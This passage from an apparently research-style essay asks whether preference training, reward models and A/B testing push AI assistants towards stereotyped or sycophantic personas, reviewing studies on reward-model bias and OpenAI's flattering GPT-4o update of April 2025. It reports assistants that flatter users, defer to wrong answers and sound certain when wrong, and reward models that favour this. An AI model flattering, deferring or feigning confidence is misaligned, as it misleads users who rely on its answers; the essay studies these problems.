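Cheng and colleagues' second experiment could be adapted into a better test. They told participants that identical replies came from either a person or an AI. Participants gave higher ratings to replies attributed to a person, and they also rated agreement higher. Researchers could replace those labels with a man's or a woman's name, keep the replies identical, and test whether criticism lowers approval more for a female-named assistant than for a male-named one. They could also add confident and hesitant versions of each reply. A larger penalty under one name would be evidence that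 a stereotype affects ratings even in plain text.

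## Whether preference-based training passes these rewards on

If training works as the earlier arithmetic assumes, a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in an assistant. For this to happen with a stereotype, the preference has to appear in the choices developers collect, the reward model has to learn it, and fine-tuning has to make the assistant's answers reflect it. Researchers have studied all three steps, but mostly one at a time and for different kinds of behaviour.

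### Agreement and doubt in people's choices

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people chose the more agreeable answers in three large collections of comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and judged whether the claim deserved support. Its verdicts matched those of most human labellers on 92 percent of 299 test items.

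| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but a reward model that learned a 59 percent preference exactly would score the more agreeable answer about 0.36 higher. That gap is larger than the 0.2 that had a strong effect in the earlier examples. The answers probably also differed in other ways, such as accuracy, so agreeableness may not explain the whole gap.

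Much of the preference was also for agreeing with users who were right. When a user made a correct factual claim, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one about 14 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed far more on mistaken claims about morality or relationships, where the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment had a margin of 2.3 points against it.

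Chatbot Arena is the dataset in which people judge answers to their own prompts, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that such people are the most biased towards agreement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in topics and instructions. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user's message showed little openness to being contradicted, so a model trained on such choices could learn to defer most to users who don't want to be corrected.

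People's choices can also discourage an assistant from admitting doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared base models, fine-tuned models, reward models and preference data to find out why the chatbots of 2023 were overconfident. They identified training on human feedback as a key cause and found that annotators were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

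An assistant may benefit from this bias just by not expressing doubt. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI's answers to questions about little-known capital cities and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Nearly 90 percent relied on it when it claimed to be certain, and nearly as many did when it made a plain statement such as "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, about 90 percent chose to look up the answer. If training only removes an assistant's expressions of doubt, people may therefore trust it about as much as if it had said it was sure.

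Both teams studied manner, but neither asked whether raters want a different manner from assistants in different jobs. Their results make it plausible that preference data reward deference and authority cues, but are not evidence that the data reward stereotypes.

### Stereotypes in reward models

There is more evidence on stereotypes at the next step. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 publicly available models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models. The other 11 were language models fine-tuned directly on preference data, and researchers can calculate an implied reward from each of them.

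One of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests used StereoSet, a collection of short descriptions with continuations that either fit or contradict a stereotype. For example, "My professor is a Hispanic man" can continue with "He came here illegally" or with "He is a legal citizen". For each of 2,123 pairs of continuations, they presented the description as a user's message and the two continuations as possible answers, then recorded which answer the model scored higher.

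They looked most closely at five reward models that do well on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Their published figures work out to the following percentages of pairs in which the stereotyped continuation scored higher:

| Reward model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 64% | 58% | 43% | 40% |
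| ArmoRM-8B | 67% | 61% | 46% | 46% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 63% | 61% | 44% | 44% |
| InternLM2-7B | 52% | 48% | 33% | 33% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 64% | 60% | 50% | 42% |

Most of these models favoured stereotypes about gender and profession but not about race or religion. An overall average would hide this pattern. Skywork-8B favoured the stereotyped continuation in 51 percent of all pairs, which looks neutral. The figures for religion are less certain because they come from just 78 pairs, and only InternLM2-7B's clearly differs from an even split.

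The gender pattern also held among the 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the continuations that contradicted them. The counts for profession were the same. On race, seven models favoured the stereotype and seven favoured continuations that contradicted it.

Raters and developers may have been quicker to reject racial and religious stereotypes because these are often plainly insulting, as in the example about the professor. Many stereotypes about gender and jobs seem milder. If so, the results fit the earlier suggestion that optimization is more likely to preserve mild stereotypes than offensive ones. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not measure how offensive people found the sentences, so this explanation is untested.

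A high RewardBench score did not predict that a model would avoid gender stereotypes. Among the 24 models with published scores, the rank correlation between the score and avoidance of gender stereotypes was −0.37, which would suggest that higher-scoring models stereotyped somewhat more. But the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it was slightly positive (0.18) among dedicated reward models. Higher scores did go with less stereotyping on race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but these correlations came mostly from differences between model families and disappeared within families.

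Another test used pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she". Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73 percent of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65 percent. ArmoRM-8B scored each version higher almost equally often. A developer who used only this test would have concluded that ArmoRM-8B had no gender bias, but in the first test it had favoured gender stereotypes more than the other four models.

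The wording of the prompt also affects these results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete the sentence, Skywork-8B's preference for male pronouns fell from 73 to 61 percent. A similar instruction in the first test changed 13 to 23 percent of individual choices but did not reverse any clear leaning on gender, profession or race.

Older reward models were less consistent. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven, mostly in 2024, and found a different pattern of stereotyping in each. On StereoSet, UltraRM favoured stereotypes about every kind of group, and LLM-Blender favoured racial ones. Some of the others gave their highest score to stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant continuations about equally often, so their scores may not have tracked the text's meaning well enough to show stereotyping. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found stereotyping in UltraRM,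 which favoured the stereotyped continuation in 68 percent of their pairs, more often than any other model they tested.

Elle also tried to steer reward models by adding information about a person's sex or other characteristics to the prompt. Of the five models tested this way, two became more likely to reward stereotyped text, one became less likely, and two hardly changed. Developers therefore cannot count on such prompts to remove a reward model's stereotypes.

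All these tests score text about other people, such as professors and technicians, rather than the assistant's own persona. A reward model that associates nurses with women does not necessarily give an AI assistant in a nursing role more reward for sounding gentle. The results show that many reward models have learned the associations that a role-fit effect would require, but not that they apply them to the assistant. The companies behind the most popular assistants also keep their reward models private, and these may behave differently.

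### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Developers normally build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, called the base model, whose leanings it can inherit. If a reward model favours a stereotype, its raters may therefore not be responsible. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

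Earlier work compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one based on Llama favored "Freedom". Similarly, among the ten models, those based on Llama ranked agency words such as "success" and "capability" higher, while those based on Gemma ranked communion words such as "friends" and "relationships" higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as would be expected if the models had different values.

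The difference was one of degree, since the ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words than agency words on average for both the Llama-based models (3.67 to 2.33) and the Gemma-based models (5 to 0).

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models, before any fine-tuning. To see whether preference data would remove it, they trained new reward models from both with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed as training went on. The Gemma-based model began to score words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based one did the same with words such as "families". But in one run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

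The difference shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion more than those built on Gemma, and even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap. Other researchers had trained two models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still differed strikingly. Their training method preserved more of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

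These results weaken any explanation based on user approval alone, because reward models trained on the same human choices can favour different things. A company that switched base models might get a reward model that puts more weight on achievement or on relationships, even if its users' tastes stayed the same. Pretraining can also influence the assistant directly, because the assistant starts from a pretrained model and training usually penalizes it for moving far from that starting point.

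User approval still has an effect, since the reward models became more alike as they were trained on the same choices. Christian and colleagues also studied only which words the models rank highly, and didn't test which manner of answering they reward. A reward model that scores "love" highest as the greatest thing in the world might still score a blunt answer about tax above a warm one.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results are another hint that some stereotyping comes from pretraining. Unlike the dedicated reward models, the language models fine-tuned directly on preference data were close to neutral on gender stereotypes. Such a model's implied reward normally measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the probability of an answer, so it leaves out what the model had learned beforehand. If the gender stereotypes came mainly from preference data, they should have appeared in these models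 too. However, the comparison is rough because these models also scored lower on RewardBench than the leading reward models and learned from different data.

Reward models can also pick up other features from their training material that don't reflect what users want. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some writing styles. A reward model could therefore favour a persona because its style is familiar from the training data rather than because people liked its character.

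### Confidence, agreement and ways to correct them

The evidence that reward models favour authority cues is stronger. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on an updated version of RewardBench, on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with otherwise identical answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model should score direct correct answers highest, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers lowest.

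All five reward models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They also often scored a wrong answer above a hedged correct one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Optimizing an assistant against such a reward model would encourage it to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

Fein and colleagues could largely correct this without retraining the reward model. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged these vectors for hedged answers and for direct ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the vector of every new answer:

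corrected vector = v − α(p · v)p

v is the original vector, p is the hedging direction scaled to a length of 1, and p · v measures how far v points in that direction. When α is 1, the method removes the hedging component completely, so it no longer affects the score.

After the correction, the reward models penalized doubt less. A model still scored the direct version higher when it could pick the right answer without any hedging, but it scored the hedged version higher when it picked the wrong answer. The five models' average accuracy on the updated RewardBench stayed at 70.1 percent, so the correction did not seem to make them worse at other comparisons.

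How much of the direction to remove depends on the model. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the reward models' preferred level matched their accuracy. Removing the direction completely raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. In the second model, the direction apparently carried useful information about whether an answer was right as well as a bias towards confidence.

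Deference was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The five models then favoured the user's answer in about 24 to 63 percent of cases. Removing a direction for agreement did not solve the problem without drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. Agreement is often deserved, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, so a correction has to account for whether the user is right. A hedge is easier to detect because it usually lies in the wording.

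Developers can also correct a reward model's biases through its training data, but they may overcorrect. Older reward models scored long answers too highly, for instance, so developers trained newer ones on data meant to remove that bias. Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models had the opposite bias, which led them to score short wrong answers above long correct ones.

Attempts to remove stereotypes carry a similar risk. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested OffsetBias-8B, a reward model trained on data designed to reduce several biases. It avoided racial and religious stereotypes more than any other high-ranking model and was perfectly balanced on the pronoun test, but it still favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet. It also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 69 percent of pairs. In the example about the professor, the irrelevant option was "The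 knee was bruised". An assistant trained with such a reward model might learn to avoid stereotypes by changing the subject, without becoming more useful or fairer.

### From the reward model to the assistant

A biased reward model matters only if an assistant learns from it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) provides the clearest test of this step. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues deliberately added gender bias to preference data and tested whether models trained on that data learned the bias. Each model recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed the person's apparent gender through names and pronouns and kept everything else the same.

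They then altered the preference data. Whenever the preferred recommendation went against the stereotype, they reversed the preference with probability q. If the original choices were evenly divided, a q of 10 percent would make the stereotyped recommendation win 55 percent of comparisons, the same slight leaning as in the earlier examples. They raised q in steps to see how the final model responded to increasing bias.

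At each level of bias, Gaebler and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model. The first was an ordinary neural reward model, which learns from the text of the answers and can pick up any pattern that predicts people's choices. The second used a rubric. A language model scored each answer on 89 separately defined behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Each reward model then picked the best answers from a fixed set, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model on them.

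With ordinary reward models, the share of stereotyped job recommendations rose substantially as the researchers added more bias to the data. The models also became more likely to match films to a person's gender, although the biased data concerned only jobs. With rubric-based rewards, job and film recommendations changed little. The team reports similar results for all three language models it trained.

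The rubric limited the bias because one item recorded whether a model treated similar people differently based on their demographic characteristics, but not which group benefited. The reward model could therefore learn to reward or penalize unequal treatment in general, but it had no direct way to learn to favor women for jobs mostly held by women. An ordinary reward model, or one trained on thumbs-up clicks, could learn that preference.

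The same design would limit a rubric's ability to learn to match an assistant's manner to its job. If an item measured gentleness and had a fixed weight, the reward model could favour gentle answers from every assistant or from none, but could not favour them only from a nursing assistant. An item such as "uses a tone suited to the situation" would bring back the risk of stereotyping, because the language model doing the scoring might have stereotypes about which tone suits a nurse. Gaebler and colleagues did not test this.

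Their experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning can transmit a gender bias from preference data. But the researchers created the bias themselves, so the experiment cannot show how much bias real raters introduce. Choosing the best answers from a fixed set is also a simpler form of optimization than repeatedly updating a model and scoring its new answers. Gaebler and colleagues note that rubric-based rewards might work less well under stronger optimization, when a model has more chances to exploit flaws in the scoring.

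Rubrics can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for 20 desirable values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They chose these values because an AI judge that emphasized them was likely to favour sycophantic answers. Some of the rules rewarded deference outright. The rule for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate [the user's] views". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

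After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained to show the opposite values and 37.9 percent after training with a neutral rubric. The gap between the paired models was 0.3 points after ten steps and 1.7 points after 500, so it was still growing when training ended. Of the values, supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

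This is direct evidence that optimization can strengthen a tendency to defer, though by far less than one might expect from the idealized arithmetic. The researchers selected values likely to produce the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values pushed the models in both directions. They also used a single small model and took the rewards from an AI judge. They did not train any model on the human choices they had examined, so their results do not measure how much sycophancy those choices would cause.

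The values in this experiment are still relevant to stereotypes, because supportiveness, empathy and social harmony belong to communion. A company that asks for a caring assistant might therefore get a more deferential one, even if it never considered gender. If it asked for a caring assistant only in jobs that people associate with women, the assistant's deference would follow the stereotype too.

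Developers can also use rubrics to reduce deference. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted a rubric-based reward to the judgements of Google's Gemma 3, the reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though Gemma had based its judgements on written principles that discouraged sycophancy. Because sycophancy was a separate item in the rubric, the researchers could see and change its weight. After the model was trained with a penalty for sycophancy, its ratings of poems and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether users said they liked the work. The same was true of its ratings of arguments, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

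Some deference also arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the training experiment. A profile of someone else had little effect. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore defer to them more without any further training. A researcher who compares assistants needs to give them all the same information about the user.

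### Following a persona from start to finish

None of the studies reviewed here traced a stereotyped persona from users' choices through a reward model to a trained assistant. Gaebler and colleagues came closest, but they added the initial bias themselves, and the stereotypes they found were in the models' advice about other people. They did not check whether the models themselves became more feminine, masculine, gentle or commanding.

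The evidence is strongest for the last step, from reward to behaviour, because two teams changed a reward and observed the trained model's behaviour change with it. The evidence that reward models learn stereotypes from people's preferences is weaker. Reward models favour some gender stereotypes, but part of this bias may come from pretraining. The evidence is weakest for the first step, that people prefer stereotyped personas. Researchers have found preferences for agreement and against expressions of doubt in the data used to train assistants, but they have not found a preference for stereotyped personas.

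Researchers could begin to fill this gap with existing data, such as Chatbot Arena votes. They could use these data to make the comparison suggested earlier between equally emotional tasks that people associate with different sexes. They could also have reward models score gentle and firm versions of the same answer, changing only whether the prompt describes the assistant as a nurse or a paramedic.

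A full test would need new training runs. Raters would compare gentle and firm versions of the same answers from assistants in several jobs. Researchers would train one reward model on the raters' real choices and another on the same pairs with winners picked at random. Any stereotype in the second reward model would come from its base model, because random choices contain no preference. Researchers would then fine-tune identical assistants with the two reward models and repeat the process with several base models. Comparing the resulting assistants would show how much of the final persona came from the raters.

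## Whether product testing passes these rewards on

Users' preferences can also shape an assistant after training, when a company decides which voice or version to release. Companies seldom explain these decisions publicly. Two of the best-documented decisions are the choice of female voices for the first voice assistants and OpenAI's release of an unusually flattering GPT-4o in April 2025. The first concerned voice and the second agreeableness, so neither is a direct test of whether companies select stereotyped personas in text.

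### Default female voices

Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant all launched in the United States with female voices between 2011 and 2016. The Star's *Gender issue* (2017) reported that Amazon said it had tested male and female voices for Alexa and that users preferred the female one. Daniel Rausch, the head of Amazon's smart-home division, later described a woman's voice as "more 'sympathetic' and better received", according to Business Insider's *A UN study suggested it's sexist for voice assistants like Siri*. Blakemore's *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (2024) quotes a Microsoft spokeswoman who called a female voice "the stronger choice" for a helpful, supportive and trustworthy assistant. Apple gave Business Insider no reason for Siri's original voice.

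9to5Google reported that Microsoft's research also found a preference for female voices. But in their public statements, the two companies gave only the conclusion, not the number of testers, the recordings they heard or the size of the preference. If testers compared one woman's recording with one man's, they may simply have preferred the better performance.

Microsoft's explanation also fits the earlier point that designers can introduce a stereotype themselves. The company wanted a helpful, supportive character, then chose the gender it thought suited that character. A user test may then only confirm that choice.

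Published research partly supports the companies. IUPUI's *Alexa, Siri, Cortana* describes a study in which women and men said they preferred female synthesized voices, which they found warmer. The men did not show this preference on an implicit measure, which infers attitudes from behaviour instead of asking about them. A company might therefore get different results from asking people which voice they like than from tracking which one they use.

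A later consumer test, *Voice Preference by Sex of the Evaluator* (2019), supported Amazon's and Microsoft's claims. The trade publication Voicebot ran it with the companies Voices.com and Pulse Labs. By then, five years after Alexa's launch, people were already used to female assistants, so the test can't show what users wanted beforehand. The result may also depend on which voices participants could choose from. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a survey in which most participants said they would prefer a robotic or gender-neutral voice to a recognizably male or female one.

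### Recordings, defaults and later changes

Brant Ward, a product manager for Google Assistant, told Business Insider that Google had wanted a male voice at launch, but the guidance at the time was that speech software performed better with a female one. Early systems reproduced a limited range of frequencies, which made higher voices easier to understand. Developers had also trained these systems mostly on female voices, according to Mental Floss' *Why do virtual assistants Siri and Alexa traditionally have female voices*.

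If Google was right, people in early tests may have preferred the female voice because it was clearer. A stereotype could still have played a part if developers recorded more women because they already thought of assistants as female.

Technology can't be the whole explanation. Siri had a male voice by default in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French, and until 2019 Google Assistant spoke Italian and Korean only in a male voice, so companies could evidently release male voices. The differences between languages are also evidence against a universal preference for female voices, unless companies ignored that preference in some countries.

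In September 2019 Google added a second voice in nine languages and regional varieties of English. Ward (2019), in *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries*, said that the app labelled voices by colour instead of gender and gave each new user in those countries one of two voices at random. Random assignment would let Google measure users' preference directly, by comparing how often they switched away from each voice. Ward wrote that many people were surprised that they did not always stick with their usual voice, but gave no figures.

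In April 2021, Apple removed Siri's default voice and added two more English voices. Apple (2021) linked these changes to its "long-standing commitment to diversity and inclusion" and did not mention user tests. A company can therefore change a persona for reasons other than approval. The history of voice assistants is good evidence that companies used customers' preferences to defend a gendered persona, but much weaker evidence that those preferences led them to choose it.

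### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update is better evidence of how product tests affect a release. It combined several changes meant to improve the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

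Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict clicks on single answers instead of choices between two answers. Lambert thinks this signal was probably too easy to over-optimize, because a model trained on several rewards at once improves fastest on the simplest one.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about what happened next. Engineers started with many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared these in an A/B test, and the clear winner was a version that staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

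The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how specific the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

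OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. HH generally did well on the company's automated evaluations, and managers decided to launch it.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

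The test users may have liked HH because each saw only their own conversations and could believe they deserved the praise. After the release, people could see that it flattered everyone, and some began baiting it into ridiculous answers. The loudest critics may also not have been typical users.

Users may have liked HH's other changes enough to tolerate its flattery, which would reconcile its success with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that users did not reward extra sycophancy. Outsiders don't know how flattering the losing candidates were, so they can't tell whether sycophancy helped or hurt HH.

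The rollback also left a milder form of the problem in place. OpenAI withdrew the blatantly sycophantic version within days and made GG, a version from late March, the default again. GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding, but it was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not introduce a less validating default model until August.

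### New rules and continuing pressure

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, it said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up information) as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

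These rules let staff overrule user approval, but the company still had strong reasons to pursue that approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Altman later called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

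OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from devoted users. According to the company, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reports that by then GPT-4o was available only to paying customers, who had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. As with default voices, usage depends partly on what a company makes easy to use, so the 0.1 percent figure is weak evidence of how many people would have preferred GPT-4o.

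Companies have published much less about how they test personality in 2026. A Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima describes new settings for ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm but not the tests behind them. Other developers may have the same weaknesses. Lambert called OpenAI's evaluation process standard practice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports that Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, warned that other assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot, faced the same problem.

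### What an A/B test records

The three measures that OpenAI names (thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers, and patterns of use) can favour different personas. Clicks come only from users who choose to rate answers. Lambert notes that users click thumbs-down in frustration but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A persona could score well on clicks by pleasing a small group of users who often click thumbs-up.

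Side-by-side choices resemble standard training data more closely. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day. OpenAI staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Training on users' choices can therefore make a model more popular without making it much more capable.

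Usage data can show whether people return, but not why. Someone may come back because the assistant solved their problem, flattered them, or gave an unclear first answer. Lambert wrote in May 2025 that the people who trained models' behaviour were not even considering retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team. Both can be true, because a company can choose between versions based on retention even if the people who trained them were not aiming for it.

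OpenAI's account does not state how long the test of HH ran. If the test compared HH with GG, it can't have lasted more than about a month, because GG was released in late March. A test that short can show whether people return the next day or week, but not whether they will tire of flattery after six months or regret following HH's advice.

Large companies can, however, detect preferences that most laboratory experiments would miss. If 60 percent of users normally return the next day and a new persona raises this to 60.5 percent, a company would need about 150,000 users in each test group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the test would include less than 0.04 percent of them. Even a slight preference could therefore decide which version a company releases.

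### How much a choice between versions can change

The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that A/B tests have probably not shaped models' behaviour much so far. Accepting or rejecting an update provides at most one bit of information, and choosing among eight candidates provides at most three. Training can draw on millions of separate choices, so it can adjust a persona far more precisely.

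But even one decision can matter if the candidates differ greatly. Suppose a company picks the candidate with the highest approval, and a trait such as gentleness varies among the candidates. If approval and gentleness both follow bell curves, the expected change in gentleness is

expected change = ρ × m(k)

Here ρ is the correlation between gentleness and approval across candidates, and k is the number of candidates. The term m(k) is how far the best of k candidates typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The winner would then be gentler than the average candidate by the following number of standard deviations:

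| Candidates | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Choosing once among five candidates, with a correlation of 0.3, changes the trait only modestly. Five such choices in a row would move it by about 1.7 standard deviations if each new set of candidates varied around the previous winner. If the candidates were almost equally gentle, even 1.7 standard deviations would be a tiny change in practice. Product testing can therefore reinforce a stereotype only if training or design has already produced versions that differ in how stereotyped they are.

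### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards could add to this pressure, because developers want their models to rank highly. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. On its chess-style scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A persona that won 55 percent of votes against an otherwise identical one would lead by about 35 points.

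In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time. If agreeableness alone explained that win rate, it would add about 63 rating points.

Developers may also be able to exploit the voting system. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Cohere Labs and cited by Lambert, describes how companies could use LMArena's lack of transparency to raise their scores. LMArena published responses. The dispute is about how fairly the site ranks models, so it provides no evidence that voters reward stereotypes.

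### How a stereotype could pass unnoticed

OpenAI missed sycophancy even though its written rules discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A developer would be even less likely to notice an assistant becoming more soothing as a nurse and firmer as a lawyer, unless it tested for that pattern. If users liked both changes, the new version would score higher on both kinds of request, and the combined score would look like a general improvement.

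Hands-on testers might not object either. HH seemed wrong to them because it praised too much, but a persona that fits a stereotype may seem natural to testers who hold that stereotype. They would need to compare the assistant's manner across several jobs to see the pattern.

Users would have the same difficulty after release. They could recognize HH's flattery from a single absurd answer, but someone who asks only for legal advice never sees how the assistant talks when playing a nurse. A female voice is much easier to notice, but Alexa had been on sale for more than four years when UNESCO published its criticism.

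## Whether users would endorse these preferences on reflection

Users who reward a stereotyped persona without noticing might be content with their preference if someone pointed it out. The argument that catering to this preference respects users' autonomy depends on this, because a company can hardly claim to respect users by catering to a preference they would reject.

Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a preference deserves this kind of respect, and the tests can give different results for the same person. For example, a woman named Ana might ask two financial assistants whether to pay off a loan early or invest the money. Both run on the same language model and give the same advice in the same words, but she trusts the one that sounds male more than the one that sounds female.

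### Wanting to have a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from desires about desires. He compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates the craving and fights it, while the other is glad of it and would try to revive it if it faded. They differ in their second-order volitions, Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

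By this test, Ana endorses her extra trust if she wants the voice to influence whose advice she follows. If she would rather judge advice by its content, she resembles the unwilling addict, since she acts on a leaning she wishes she didn't have. But she may well have no view, because she has never noticed the leaning. Frankfurt called a creature without any second-order volitions a "wanton", and thought that ordinary adults also act wantonly at times. If Ana has no view, her thumbs-up is not evidence that she endorses the preference or that she rejects it.

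Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so it isn't clear why it should take priority. If Ana grew up hearing that men understand money, that may explain both why she trusts a male voice and why she is comfortable trusting it.

### Preferences adapted to circumstances

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) looks at where preferences come from. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour anyway. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They adjust to what is available without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate decision to accept one's situation. One way to detect them is to change the options and see whether the preference changes too. People may also change a preference because they learned something from trying the new options, but that change should last if the options disappear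 again, whereas an adaptive preference should change back.

Ana can choose either assistant today, so her preference is not a plain case of sour grapes. But her trust may have formed when every bank manager and market pundit she came across was a man. To apply Elster's test, someone would have to give her a good female-sounding adviser for several months, see whether she came to trust male and female advisers equally, and then take that adviser away. If she went back to thinking that women are unsuited to the job, her opinion would depend on which advisers were available to her.

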